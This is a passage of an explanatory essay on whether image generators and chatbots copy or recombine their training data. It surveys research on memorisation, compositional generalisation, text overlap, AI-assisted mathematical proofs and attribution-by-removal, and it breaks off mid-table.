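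Later studies have narrowed what the experiment shows. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained networks of two different designs on two separate sets of 30,000 faces, and all four networks produced similar faces from the same noise. So did a Wiener filter, which uses only the average picture in a training set and how its pixel values vary together. These statistics are almost the same for any two large random samples of faces. When the researchers divided the photographs so that the statistics of the two sets differed, the networks' pictures were much less alike.

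So the two networks produce nearly the same faces because their training sets, though separate, are alike. A model trained on watercolours and one trained on manga would have much less in common. The experiment shows that the output hardly depends on which faces are in the set, but it doesn't show that the output is independent of the kind of pictures in the set. Any artist can correctly say that the model needed pictures like theirs, and the company can correctly reply that the model would have drawn nearly the same face without that artist's pictures.

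The agreement also weakens in the details. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found that two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 CelebA pictures corrected the same slightly noisy pictures differently. Wang and colleagues' theory predicts something similar, because models need more training pictures to learn fine detail than broad layout.

Noise played a larger part in the result of the 2023 experiment than the usual description suggests. The sampling method adds a little fresh noise at every step, and the original researchers gave both networks the same fresh noise as well as the same starting noise. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) used the original networks but varied the two kinds of noise separately. They scored the similarity of the networks' outputs on a scale where 1 means a match and 0 means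 no relation. The average was 0.91 when the networks shared the fresh noise, and 0.89 when they shared it but started from different noise. When the fresh noise differed, the average was 0.02.

This corrects the popular summary, in which the starting noise alone determines the picture, but the main finding still holds. Wang and colleagues used a sampling method that adds no noise after the start, and their networks still produced nearly the same pictures. The full sequence of noise is like the instructions for the flyer, and the two models turn the same instructions into nearly the same picture.

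Emmerling and colleagues also trained two networks on separate sets of only 500 butterfly pictures, and their outputs also agreed, provided that the networks shared the fresh noise. Agreement can therefore occur with sets far smaller than 100,000 pictures. Each network went through its set only 50 times, and the length of training matters a good deal.

### When a model starts to copy

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*) tracked networks of about 4 million weights through very long training on small greyscale pictures of faces from the CelebA dataset. They varied the training set from 128 to 32,768 pictures and counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

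The network began making good faces after about 100,000 adjustments to its weights, whatever the size of the training set. It began copying training pictures after about 300 adjustments for every picture in the set, or roughly 300,000 for a set of 1,024 pictures and 2.5 million for a set of 8,192. In between, it made good faces that weren't copies, and this period was longer for larger sets. On these figures, a set of fewer than about 330 pictures would have no such period, because copying would begin before the faces were good.

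Larger sets delayed copying even when each picture was used equally often. The researchers tested this by having the network use the whole set for every adjustment, so the delay can't be explained simply by a program with more pictures using each one less often. Their explanation is that the exact score has a smooth part, nearly the same for any sample of faces, and a jagged part that depends on the particular pictures. Networks learn smooth functions first, and with more training pictures the jagged part becomes more irregular and takes longer to learn. This is close to Chen's account, but adds that the network's score is smoothed because training stops before the cliffs form.

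Larger networks reach both stages sooner, and with a fixed amount of training they need more images to avoid copying. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), doubling the training set from 512 to 1,024 images raised the share of new outputs from 34% to 100% for one network and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. Training length was fixed, so each image in the smaller set was also repeated more often. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found the same effect of network size on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches.

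In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) consider it largely settled why big commercial models mostly don't copy. The training time needed before copying starts grows with the training set, and with a very large set it is longer than any reasonable training run. They think researchers should now ask what a network learns before it starts to copy, which nobody has fully explained.

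They also distinguish novelty, meaning that outputs aren't copies, from fidelity, meaning that outputs resemble the real thing. Generalisation requires both. Random static is novel but doesn't resemble real pictures, and a program that returns its training pictures has high fidelity without producing anything new. The usual quality scores measure only fidelity. When Marion and Wu trained networks on CIFAR-10 until the networks copied, they got almost the same scores whether they compared the outputs with the training pictures or with pictures the network had never seen, so a company that watched only these scores would not notice that its model had begun to copy.

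A model can also generalise on most subjects while memorising a few pictures, as the early versions of Stable Diffusion did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even a smoothed score can lead back to a picture that appears many times in the training set or has no near neighbours, because other pictures take little of the weight in the score.

Training for long enough on two to five hundred pictures of one kind is therefore a risk, even in a field where large models seem safe. The size of a model's training set is a poor guide to how densely it covers a given subject. The set may contain millions of pictures of dogs and only a handful of some rare subject.

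### What the mathematics proves about creativity

In July 2026 Google published Chen's *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (2026), a summary for general readers, and the press took up the word "creativity". In Creative Bloq's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?*, Tom May accepted the mathematics but objected to the word, arguing that a model that finds a point between two training images "is doing geometry, not self-expression". He contrasted this with Van Gogh, whose skies he traced to Japanese prints, mental illness and years of experiments with paint, and with Monet, who he said painted Rouen Cathedral repeatedly because he wanted to know how light changed it.

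Chen defined the word narrowly, as the ability to produce novel data instead of memorising the training set, and the result supports the headline in that sense. Under Chen's simplified conditions, a smoothed score moves some samples to points that are on the right surface but not in the training set. This contradicts the view that a diffusion model can only return or paste together what it has stored.

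But a picture can easily be a new point. Random static is one, and so is a training photograph with one pixel changed. Requiring fidelity rules out the static, and a sensible threshold for copying rules out the altered photograph. The remaining pictures look real and aren't near-copies, but the same is true of frames from a security camera, and few people would call each frame a creative work. The theory doesn't measure whether a picture is valuable or interesting, or whether anyone is its author, so it can't refute a critic who means those things by "new".

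May objects that the model has no reason for making the picture, but the person who typed the prompt may have had one. The objection also doesn't refute the mathematical answer to the narrower charge of copying. May is right, though, that the theory has no bearing on the complaint many artists care about most. Showing how outputs differ from the training pictures doesn't settle whether companies should have used those pictures without permission or payment.

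## New combinations of known things in pictures, text and proofs

Most people who use an image generator want familiar things in an arrangement nobody has drawn, like the dog in the artists' lawsuit, rather than a face halfway between two other faces. The artists' lawyers ran the prompt for that dog. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) describes the results, which serve as a small experiment on whether a generator can join things that never appeared together in its training set.

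### The dog in the baseball cap

The lawyers had predicted that Stable Diffusion would struggle with this prompt. Of the four dogs in the pictures they printed, only one seemed to be eating ice cream, and two seemed to be eating meat.

Four pictures are a small sample, and the errors in them don't fit the clipart comparison well. With clipart, it is easy to choose the right items if the library has them, but hard to make them fit together. Stable Diffusion had the opposite problem. It drew dogs eating, but gave them meat instead of ice cream, probably because dogs in photographs eat meat more often.

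Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) ran a larger test in *GenEval*. They wrote 553 prompts about everyday objects, many in unlikely pairs, and used an object detector to check whether each picture matched its prompt. They also tested a program that returns the existing picture whose CLIP description best matches the prompt, which is what the lawyers said Stable Diffusion does. The table gives the share of pictures that passed on three kinds of prompt. The GPT-4o figures come from *GPT-ImgEval* (Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used the same test.

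| System | Two named objects | Two objects, each in a stated colour | One object in a stated position relative to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up existing pictures | 22% | 0% | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 6% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74% | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 61% | 75% |

The lawyers' suspicion had some basis when they filed, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 did little better than a lookup when a prompt specified colours or positions. But they wrote that such a system can never exceed the limits of its training images, and two years later another generator passed most of the tests that the lookup failed. The leading generators of 2026 easily draw the dog, the cap and the ice cream.

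The exact percentages are less reliable for newer models. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath and colleagues (2025) found that the automatic checker's scores differed from those of human judges by up to 17.7 percentage points on recent models. They concluded that the old test had become too easy to show differences between these models, and wrote a harder one whose prompts combine more elements, on which current models did worse.

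Some failures come directly from what the training pictures have in common. Early in 2025 the YouTuber Alex O'Connor showed that ChatGPT could not draw a wine glass filled to the brim, however the user phrased the request. Photographs of wine almost always show a partly full glass, so ChatGPT drew one even when asked for a full glass. Its next image generator, released that March, could fill the glass to the brim. OpenAI keeps the training set secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the new generator had learned what "full" means for glasses in general or had trained on pictures of overfilled wine glasses.

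### Fitting the cap to the head

Suppose a clipart library has 100 dogs, 50 caps and 20 ice creams. A user can combine one of each in 100,000 ways, including ways the library's owner never thought of. If novelty only required a combination that nobody had made before, clipart would provide it too.

Putting the three items on one page doesn't make a picture of a dog wearing a cap. A real cap pushes the ears down or out, and its brim throws a shadow across the eyes. The shadow depends on the shape of the brim, the shape of the dog's forehead and the direction of the light, so neither the cap's file nor the dog's can include it. The tongue flattens the ice cream where it touches, and a little ends up on the nose. Moving, resizing and recolouring the items can't produce these effects. The user would have to paint them in, or the library would have to stock 100,000 finished scenes instead of 170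 items, and many more to cover different angles and lighting.

An image generator can draw a dog in a cap, with a realistic fit and shadow, even if no training picture shows that combination, because thousands of other pictures show hats on heads and shadows under brims. It reuses relations between things, such as how a soft object sits on a round one, and nobody can cut out and paste a relation. A critic can reasonably call this recombination too, but the parts are then general facts about hats and light, which is very different from claiming that the picture contains somebody's drawing.

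Generators learn such relations only roughly. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers using only geometric information, such as perspective lines or the relation between objects and their shadows, rather than pixels. The classifiers reliably separated generated pictures from photographs. The generators they tested are now old, but the result illustrates that a shadow can look right to a casual viewer and still be in the wrong place.

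### How a model learns to combine

Nobody can check every combination in a training set of billions of pictures, so researchers have studied the question with small artificial sets. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained a diffusion model on simple shapes that differed in form (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training set had only four of the eight possible combinations: a large red circle, a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small red circle.

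The model first learned to draw the four kinds it trained on, then kinds that differ from a training picture in one respect, such as a large blue triangle. It learned to draw the small blue triangle last, which differs from every training picture in at least two respects. It needed many more training steps to learn combinations involving a rare attribute.

Success on the unseen kinds seemed to arrive suddenly, which the researchers explained with multiplication. A picture counts as correct only if its form, colour and size are all correct. If the model gets each one right half the time, independently, it gets all three right 12.5% of the time. At 80% each, the figure is 51%, and at 95% it is 86%. Steady improvement on each attribute therefore looks like a sudden jump in the share of correct pictures. The same arithmetic helps to explain why early generators could draw a dog or a cap but failed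 on a dog in a cap eating ice cream.

This experiment contradicts the lawyers' reasoning that a system must struggle with a combination missing from its training images. But it is poor evidence against the clipart comparison, because anyone with clipart software could make a small blue triangle by shrinking and recolouring a large red one. The shapes also don't touch, cast shadows or have to fit each other.

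Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, studied data in which the parts do have to fit together. In their artificial language, each symbol stands for a group of smaller symbols, which stand for smaller groups in turn, as a street scene contains a dog, whose head has ears. Suppose there are 32 symbols at every level, each symbol can expand into any of 8 permitted pairs, and a top symbol expands three times, into a string of eight symbols. The three levels then have 3 × 32 × 8 = 768 rules. If no pair belongs to two symbols, those rules generate 32 × 8⁷ strings, or about 67 million. A model that had learned the 768 rules could write millions of correct strings it had never trained on.

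The model has to discover the rules from examples, and the researchers think it does so by noticing context. Two pairs that stand for the same larger symbol appear in the same surroundings, so a learner can group them without knowing anything about that symbol. In pictures, for example, caps and woolly hats both appear on heads. Once the model has grouped the small parts, it can group larger ones. Larger parts have longer contexts, which take more examples to recognise, so the model learns small-scale rules first.

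A model with a moderate amount of data should therefore produce output that makes sense locally but not as a whole. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports that output stays coherent over longer distances with longer training or more examples. The researchers confirmed this in diffusion models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and on ImageNet photographs.

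So "collage" describes a half-trained generator better than a well-trained one. The half-trained model produces convincing pieces that don't belong together, like the three-legged trousers from the small networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied. Those networks were designed in a way that kept them from using the whole picture at once, so more data would not have fixed the problem. According to Favero and colleagues, more data does extend the distance over which the pieces agree.

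### How much ordinary text is copied

With text, researchers can search for each phrase. Most people ask a chatbot for a letter or an explanation rather than trying to extract novels from it. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave popular chatbots innocent requests of that sort. They then took every run of at least 50 characters (eight or nine words) from the answers and searched for it in a huge collection of web text, which stood in for the secret training sets.

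Depending on the model and the task, up to 15% of the chatbots' text matched strings of text on the web. In the worst individual answers, all of it did. So most of a typical answer was not copied, but the overlap was far greater than in people's writing on the same tasks. Asking the chatbots to avoid copying reduced the average overlap but did not eliminate the worst cases.

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2025), by Lu, Sclar and colleagues, describes a program that tries to rebuild a text from exact or nearly exact snippets found on the web. The less of the text it can rebuild, the higher the text scores. Professional authors scored 66.2% higher on average than language models. The extra training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot lowered the score by 30.1% on average, so some of the sameness of chatbot prose seems to come from that stage. The professional authors' texts also contained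 snippets that the program could find elsewhere.

Older studies could search the models' actual training text because it was public. Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, counted how many runs of tokens in a model's output were missing from its training set. Runs of more than four tokens were new less often in the model's text than in human writing, while shorter runs were new more often. Larger models produced fewer new runs. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, studied OpenAI's GPT-2 and found copied passages more than 1,000 words long. The model also invented words, most of them properly formed, and the overall structure of its sentences was at least as novel as in human writing.

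### Sentences, words and letters

These measurements depend on the length of the text being matched. An essay assembled from other people's sentences is a patchwork, but every essay uses words that other people have used. Even the words GPT-2 invented were made of existing stems and endings, which are themselves made of existing letters.

This doesn't make the distinction between copying and writing arbitrary. One way to stop the regress is to set a minimum length at which a piece can identify its source. For photographs, a 15-pixel patch was large enough and a 5-pixel patch was not. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because much of each word is predictable from what came before. Picking out one page among a billion takes about 30 bits, so around 30 characters, or five or six words, could in principle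 be enough. Aerni and colleagues required 50 characters, which is well above that.

The estimate is an average, and stock phrases fall far below it. "At the end of the day, it all comes down to" is more than 40 characters long but can't be traced to any particular writer. A match of that length therefore also needs to be checked for how many different sources contain it. Counting all such matches as copying overstates how much a chatbot takes from particular writers, while counting only page-long matches would miss a copied paragraph. By either standard, most of the text that people ordinarily get from a chatbot is not assembled from recognisable pieces of other people's writing.

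### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proofs are a harder test of the premise that combining known parts never produces anything new, because everyone agrees that the parts of a proof are old. Each step has to follow from earlier steps by accepted rules. If the premise were true, proofs would be the clearest examples of work that contains nothing new.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$, and let $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ be a smooth formula that approximates it. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error stays small:

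$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant $C$. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker. It allows the error to grow like $x^{\theta}$, where $\theta$ is some fixed number below 1 instead of one half.

OpenAI announced an AI proof of the weaker statement on 6 October 2026, among 377 results. Mathematicians had long expected any such proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this one revealed hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose own techniques the proof partly relied on, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who also developed some of those techniques, called the implications "staggering". Human experts have unpacked the proof, so their description of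 it is well informed. The two remarks are compatible because the proof used familiar ideas to establish a new theorem.

The proof of the full hypothesis came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step is valid. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

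Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. He also recounts a remark that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, made in March 2026. Tao thought such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The second is a recombination, so in Tao's view, joining old subjects in a new way could count as the kind of advance needed to solve the problem.

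Zador tried to measure how widely the proof draws on different fields of mathematics. He sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields and counted how often one step relies on a step from a different field. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of its links crossed between fields. Both figures were the highest of the five, which included OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and three proofs by people. The method is crude. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, had software assign whole files to fields by their names and the names of the results inside them, and he sorted two of the proofs more roughly than the rest. Five proofs are also too few to compare people with machines. But the result fits what mathematicians had told him, that AI proofs draw on more areas than human ones.

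Alpöge describes the argument as a mix of old and new, and traces it to a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. If a polynomial of degree $D$ is zero $M$ times over at each of $N$ points, then $N$ can't exceed $D/M$, so a larger $M$ gives a tighter limit. Being zero many times over is defined using derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method couldn't be applied to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

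Alpöge says he set the direction by trying to combine two ideas, one of them new, that had worked together on a toy problem. Claude then found that theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another, could replace the repeated zeros. It proposed applying theta lifts in a chain whose length grows like the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge expected that step alone to astonish other mathematicians. By his account, most of the tools were known, but the way of using them and some of the ideas were new.

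All of this is provisional because people do not yet understand the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, as quoted by McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, remarked, "We don't even know why the theorem is true". Simpler versions of the proof may show that it depends on a concept nobody has named yet, or that it is a roundabout version of something familiar.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". The program AlphaGo played Move 37 in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and commentators first took it for a mistake. Every move in Go places a stone on an empty point, and Move 37 was as legal as any other, but people were surprised that a strong player would choose it.

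### The elliptic-curve records

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and mathematicians look for solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are both fractions. For example, $y^2 = x^3 - 2$ has the solution $x = 3$, $y = 5$. The line that just touches the curve at that point meets the curve again at $x = 1.29$, $y = 0.383$, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating steps of this kind gives infinitely many solutions, all from the first one.

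A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions this way, not counting those that only lead round in a loop. The example has rank 1. High ranks are extremely rare, and nobody knows whether they have a limit. Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and with Zev Klagsbrun he reached 29 in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the old record in days, after mathematicians had spent years on their searches.

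By late November the record stood at 32, with three such curves among the roughly 10 billion billion that people had searched. The entry for one of them on a list of records, *Rank ≥ 32*, credits Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist. The curve's equation ends in a constant with 106 digits. Below it are 32 independent solutions, and anyone with a computer can check that each one satisfies the equation.

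All the new curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface in a suitable way. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb called AI "a real participant in the search" but stressed that a person had built the surface used for the records two decades earlier. It was the only surface known to be useful for this until Li began finding others in August.

Less is new here than in the Riemann case. Nobody had ever identified a curve of such high rank, but the method is mostly old. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped to find one of the three curves, thinks that settling whether ranks have a limit would take "some kind of genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one. Combes had half expected a new record every week, which would have suggested that someone had a general method for producing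 high ranks, but that didn't happen.

Anyone can write down an elliptic curve, just as anyone can open a clipart library. But there are infinitely many curves, and almost none are of interest. Choosing the right one takes so much work that mathematicians treat the choice as a discovery.

### Human theorems

A mathematical proof is, by definition, assembled from existing parts. Lean has a fixed set of logical rules, and users normally add three axioms. A person's proof in Lean uses the same rules and axioms as Claude's. If nothing made from existing parts can be new, then Alpöge and Claude proved nothing new, and neither did anyone else who worked from accepted axioms.

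Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, would not count as new under this test, though few people would say it added nothing new to mathematics. Gerhard Frey had suggested, and Ken Ribet had proved, that a counterexample to the theorem would produce an elliptic curve with no partner among modular forms, a family of highly symmetric functions. By extending techniques that other mathematicians had developed, Wiles proved that no such curve exists.

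Nobody owns the axioms that a proof combines, whereas the pictures in a training set belong to the people who drew them. This difference matters to whether a company owes those people money, but it doesn't affect whether the result is new, because a collage of stolen photographs is as new as the same collage made from photographs the artist paid for.

Another reply is that a new theorem needs somebody who understands it. Mathematicians have a version of this view. In a lecture on mathematics and AI, quoted by McBurnett, Tao says the important work is to give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". The Riemann proof is incomplete by that standard. But experts have worked through the quasi-Riemann proof and still describe it as a synthesis of known ideas, so it remained a recombination even after they understood it.

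The critic could also reserve the word "new" for work that introduces a concept, which Dunn's description suggests the quasi-Riemann proof did not do. This position is consistent, but it would exclude most published theorems, since they introduce no concepts either.

The mathematical cases refute the general claim that recombination can't yield anything new, but they don't show that any particular picture is new in a way that matters. A proof answers a question someone had already asked, and a computer can check the answer. There is no such check for a picture of a dog eating ice cream, so whether the combination is worth anything depends on what people value in pictures.

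## Whether an output can be traced to particular training works

Removing an item from a clipart library changes only the flyers that would have used it. In work done at MIT and published in Nature Communications in August 2026, the computer scientists Dai and Gifford ran the equivalent test on image generators. They left out training works one at a time and had the model make the same picture again. Some omissions changed the picture a great deal when the training set was small, but often no single omission made a visible difference when it was large.

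### How to leave out one work

Dai and Gifford call a generated picture attributable to a piece of training data if the model, trained without that piece and given the same prompt and random noise, would have produced a different picture. A piece can be one image, every image of one person, or every work by one artist. If no piece meets this definition, the picture is unattributable. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causes in this way in 1973.

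The obvious way to run this test is to train a new model without each work in turn. For a set of 50,000 artworks, that means 50,000 extra models, which would take about 270 years to train on one machine at two days each. Earlier researchers therefore estimated each work's influence without removing it.

Dai and Gifford built a generator that lets them remove a training picture's influence with little computation. It is an ensemble, a group of separately trained diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the training set. At each round of noise removal, every model predicts the noise, and the program averages the predictions. To remove a picture, the researchers switch off every model that trained on it.

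This works only if switching off those components doesn't remove other pictures too. Suppose an ensemble has four components and two of them train on each picture. There are six possible pairs, so six pictures can each have their own. Switching off components 1 and 2 removes the picture assigned to that pair, but every other picture survives in component 3 or 4. According to *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the study, most of the ensembles had 22 components, and half of the components trained on each picture. That allows 705,432 combinations, and 34 components split the same way would allow 2.3 billion.

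For each generated picture, the researchers made one alternative version for every possible omission. The counterfactual radius is the distance from the original to the version that differed most, so a small radius means that no single omission changes the picture much. They measured distance in pixels and also compared the pictures' descriptions in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, because two pictures can differ in many pixels and still show the same thing.

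### Attribution decay

The researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothing, photographs and art. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, an effect they call attribution decay. The decline roughly followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in the training set divides the radius by the same factor. The fitted curve had an R² of 0.85 for pixel distance and 0.59 for OpenCLIP distance. The trend is clear, but the scatter is large, especially for OpenCLIP distance, so the size of a training set gives only a rough idea of how attributable a generator's pictures are.

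The researchers also left out all the images of one person in six ensembles, and all the works of one artist in two. The radius shrank in these tests too. One of the two art ensembles had trained on 1,336 artworks, and the closest match to one of its pictures was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the ensemble produced a significantly different picture. The other had trained on 50,000 artworks, and the closest match to one of its pictures was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Leaving out everything by Jones hardly changed the picture.

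The evidence on artists is more limited than that on single images because it compares only two ensembles, which trained on different kinds of art. The ensemble with the smaller training set, which consisted of painted faces, made noticeably blurrier pictures.

Dai and Gifford tested several other explanations for the decay. Averaging the many components of an ensemble might itself dilute the influence of any one picture, so they also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. Each model left out a different image, except for two trained on the complete sets. The radius was smaller for the larger set, but this check covers only small sets of digits.

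The radius might have shrunk only because one picture is a smaller share of a large set and so matters less. To test this, the researchers divided the digits into 96 groups and left out one group at a time. This removed the same proportion of each set, about 3 pictures from a set of 256 and about 85 from a set of 8,192. The radius still shrank, as it did when they used text prompts and when every set went through training the same number of times.

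The study's title describes outputs as often unattributable, but how often depends on how much change counts. Leaving out almost any training data changes some pixel slightly. To look for pictures that don't change at all, the researchers trained an ensemble on 59,984 digits in pure black and white, sorted into 190 random groups. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 (0.4%) came out identical whichever group they left out. The other unattributable pictures do change, but too little to matter, and *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* acknowledges that the threshold depends on the context.

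### The most similar picture is often not a cause

Most people would trace a generated picture by looking for the training picture it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this method by finding the closest match, removing it from the training data and generating the picture again. If the new picture still most resembled the removed one, the removed picture couldn't have caused the resemblance.

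A match sometimes changes for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also recorded how often it stayed the same when they left out a random picture instead. If the match stays the same 60% of the time without the closest picture and 80% of the time without a random one, the estimated share of wrong attributions is 60 divided by 80, or 75%. In two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing, this share rose almost steadily as the training set grew.

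*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) instead scores training pictures by comparing them with the output, without using the model. It argues that people can often tell which training images probably inspired a picture without knowing how the picture was made, and reports that its scores remain reliable across different models. A method like this can find resemblances, but if leaving the most similar picture out of training changes nothing, the resemblance is poor evidence that the model needed that picture.

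### Limits of the removal test

The study's largest training set had 162,770 images, while commercial models train on up to about a billion. No one has run the test on a commercial generator, and doing so would be hard because companies don't build their models from components that outsiders can switch off. The study also covers only diffusion models. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether language models behave the same way.

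A large model can still produce a near-copy of a particular training picture, as Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues found with Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. Dai and Gifford acknowledge this, but some press coverage did not. Gizmodo reported in *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* that even when an output looks exactly like an artist's work, removing that work leaves the output the same. Dai and Gifford's study doesn't support that claim for memorised pictures. If a model outputs a near-copy of a photograph that appears once in its training set, removing the photograph should change the output.

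Removing an image file may also fail to remove the work. Paul Melcher, an image-licensing specialist, points out in Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources* that a well-known painting survives in other reproductions, crops and descriptions. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reports Dai's view that a model trained without any of David Hockney's works might still produce something similar to *A Bigger Splash*, because parodies and other traces of the painting would remain in the training set. In that case the removal test would show that Hockney's own files made no difference, even though the picture derived from his painting.

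### A thousand ducks

Suppose a clipart library contains a thousand nearly identical ducks, and someone uses one on a flyer. If the library's owner had deleted that duck beforehand, the user would have picked another and the flyer would look almost the same. By the removal test, no single duck is responsible for the flyer. But the flyer still uses clipart, and it would have no duck if the owner had deleted all thousand.

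A clipart library can show attribution decay. Suppose it has 11 ducks, evenly spaced in height from 2 to 12 centimetres, and the user always takes the one closest to the height they want. If that duck is removed, they take the next closest, which differs by 1 centimetre. With 1,001 ducks covering the same range, the difference is a tenth of a millimetre. The change is roughly inversely proportional to the number of ducks, which is a power law. Attribution decay therefore can't show that a generator works differently from a clipart library.

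The test of the most similar picture does separate clipart from generators. The flyer contains a whole duck from the library, so its closest match is always the duck the user took. If the owner deletes that duck, the closest match becomes its replacement. The share of wrong attributions would stay at zero however many ducks the library had, whereas it rose in Dai and Gifford's ensembles. This is evidence that generators don't take whole items from their training sets, though they could still blend many pictures or combine small patches.

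Testing causes one at a time can fail when an effect has more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call overdetermination. If two people each put a lethal dose of poison in the same glass, the drinker would still have died if only one of them had done so. Testing the doses separately would suggest that neither caused the death, though together they did.

Dai and Gifford think something similar explains attribution decay. They conjecture that the features a model needs are repeated many times across the training set, so the rest of the set can make up for the loss of any one work. If so, removing duplicates, which usually reduces copying, might make outputs easier to attribute. They would also expect attribution decay in other kinds of model, since the repetition is in the data.

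Two other studies fit this conjecture. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, removed a random 40% of the training pictures and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model made pictures very similar to the original model's when both started from the same noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had earlier trained models on two sets of face photographs that had none in common, and the models made nearly the same faces.

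A generated picture can depend on a group of training photographs even if the model could still produce it without any one of them. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) used a model trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs. They altered the model to unlearn one generated picture, then checked which training photographs it handled worse as a result. They treated those photographs as the most influential and trained a new model without them. The new model could not produce the original picture.

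In the MIT article, Gifford describes the models as creative and says they make "brand new outputs". The removal test alone doesn't support that, because the duck flyer also passes it. Dai is more cautious about what the result means for artists, and told Yavuz that if every artist withdrew their work, "obviously the model wouldn't exist". The European Parliament's *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright* (2025) similarly describes generators as persistently dependent on their training data.

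Critics are right that generators depend on artists' work as a whole, and Dai and Gifford's results don't contradict that. But a critic will usually lack evidence that a particular generated picture came from a particular artist's work, unless the picture is a near-copy.

### Attribution to groups

If single works rarely matter, researchers can try to trace a picture to a larger group of works, such as an art style. Dai and Gifford note that attribution becomes trivial if the whole training set counts as one group, since every picture depends on it. They leave open whether any smaller grouping avoids attribution decay, but their results suggest that it would have to be broader than one artist's works.

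In *GUDA*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Murata, Takida and colleagues measure how much each group of training examples influences a given picture. The most reliable method is to train a new model without each group and see how much less probable the picture becomes than under the original model. The group whose removal lowers the probability most has the most influence. GUDA instead gives the original model a little extra training so that it behaves as if one group had been missing. For ten classes of CIFAR-10 pictures, this took about 2 hours instead of 208.

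The table shows how often each method named the same most influential group as full retraining. The art test used 16 styles.

| Method | CIFAR-10 classes | Art styles |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |
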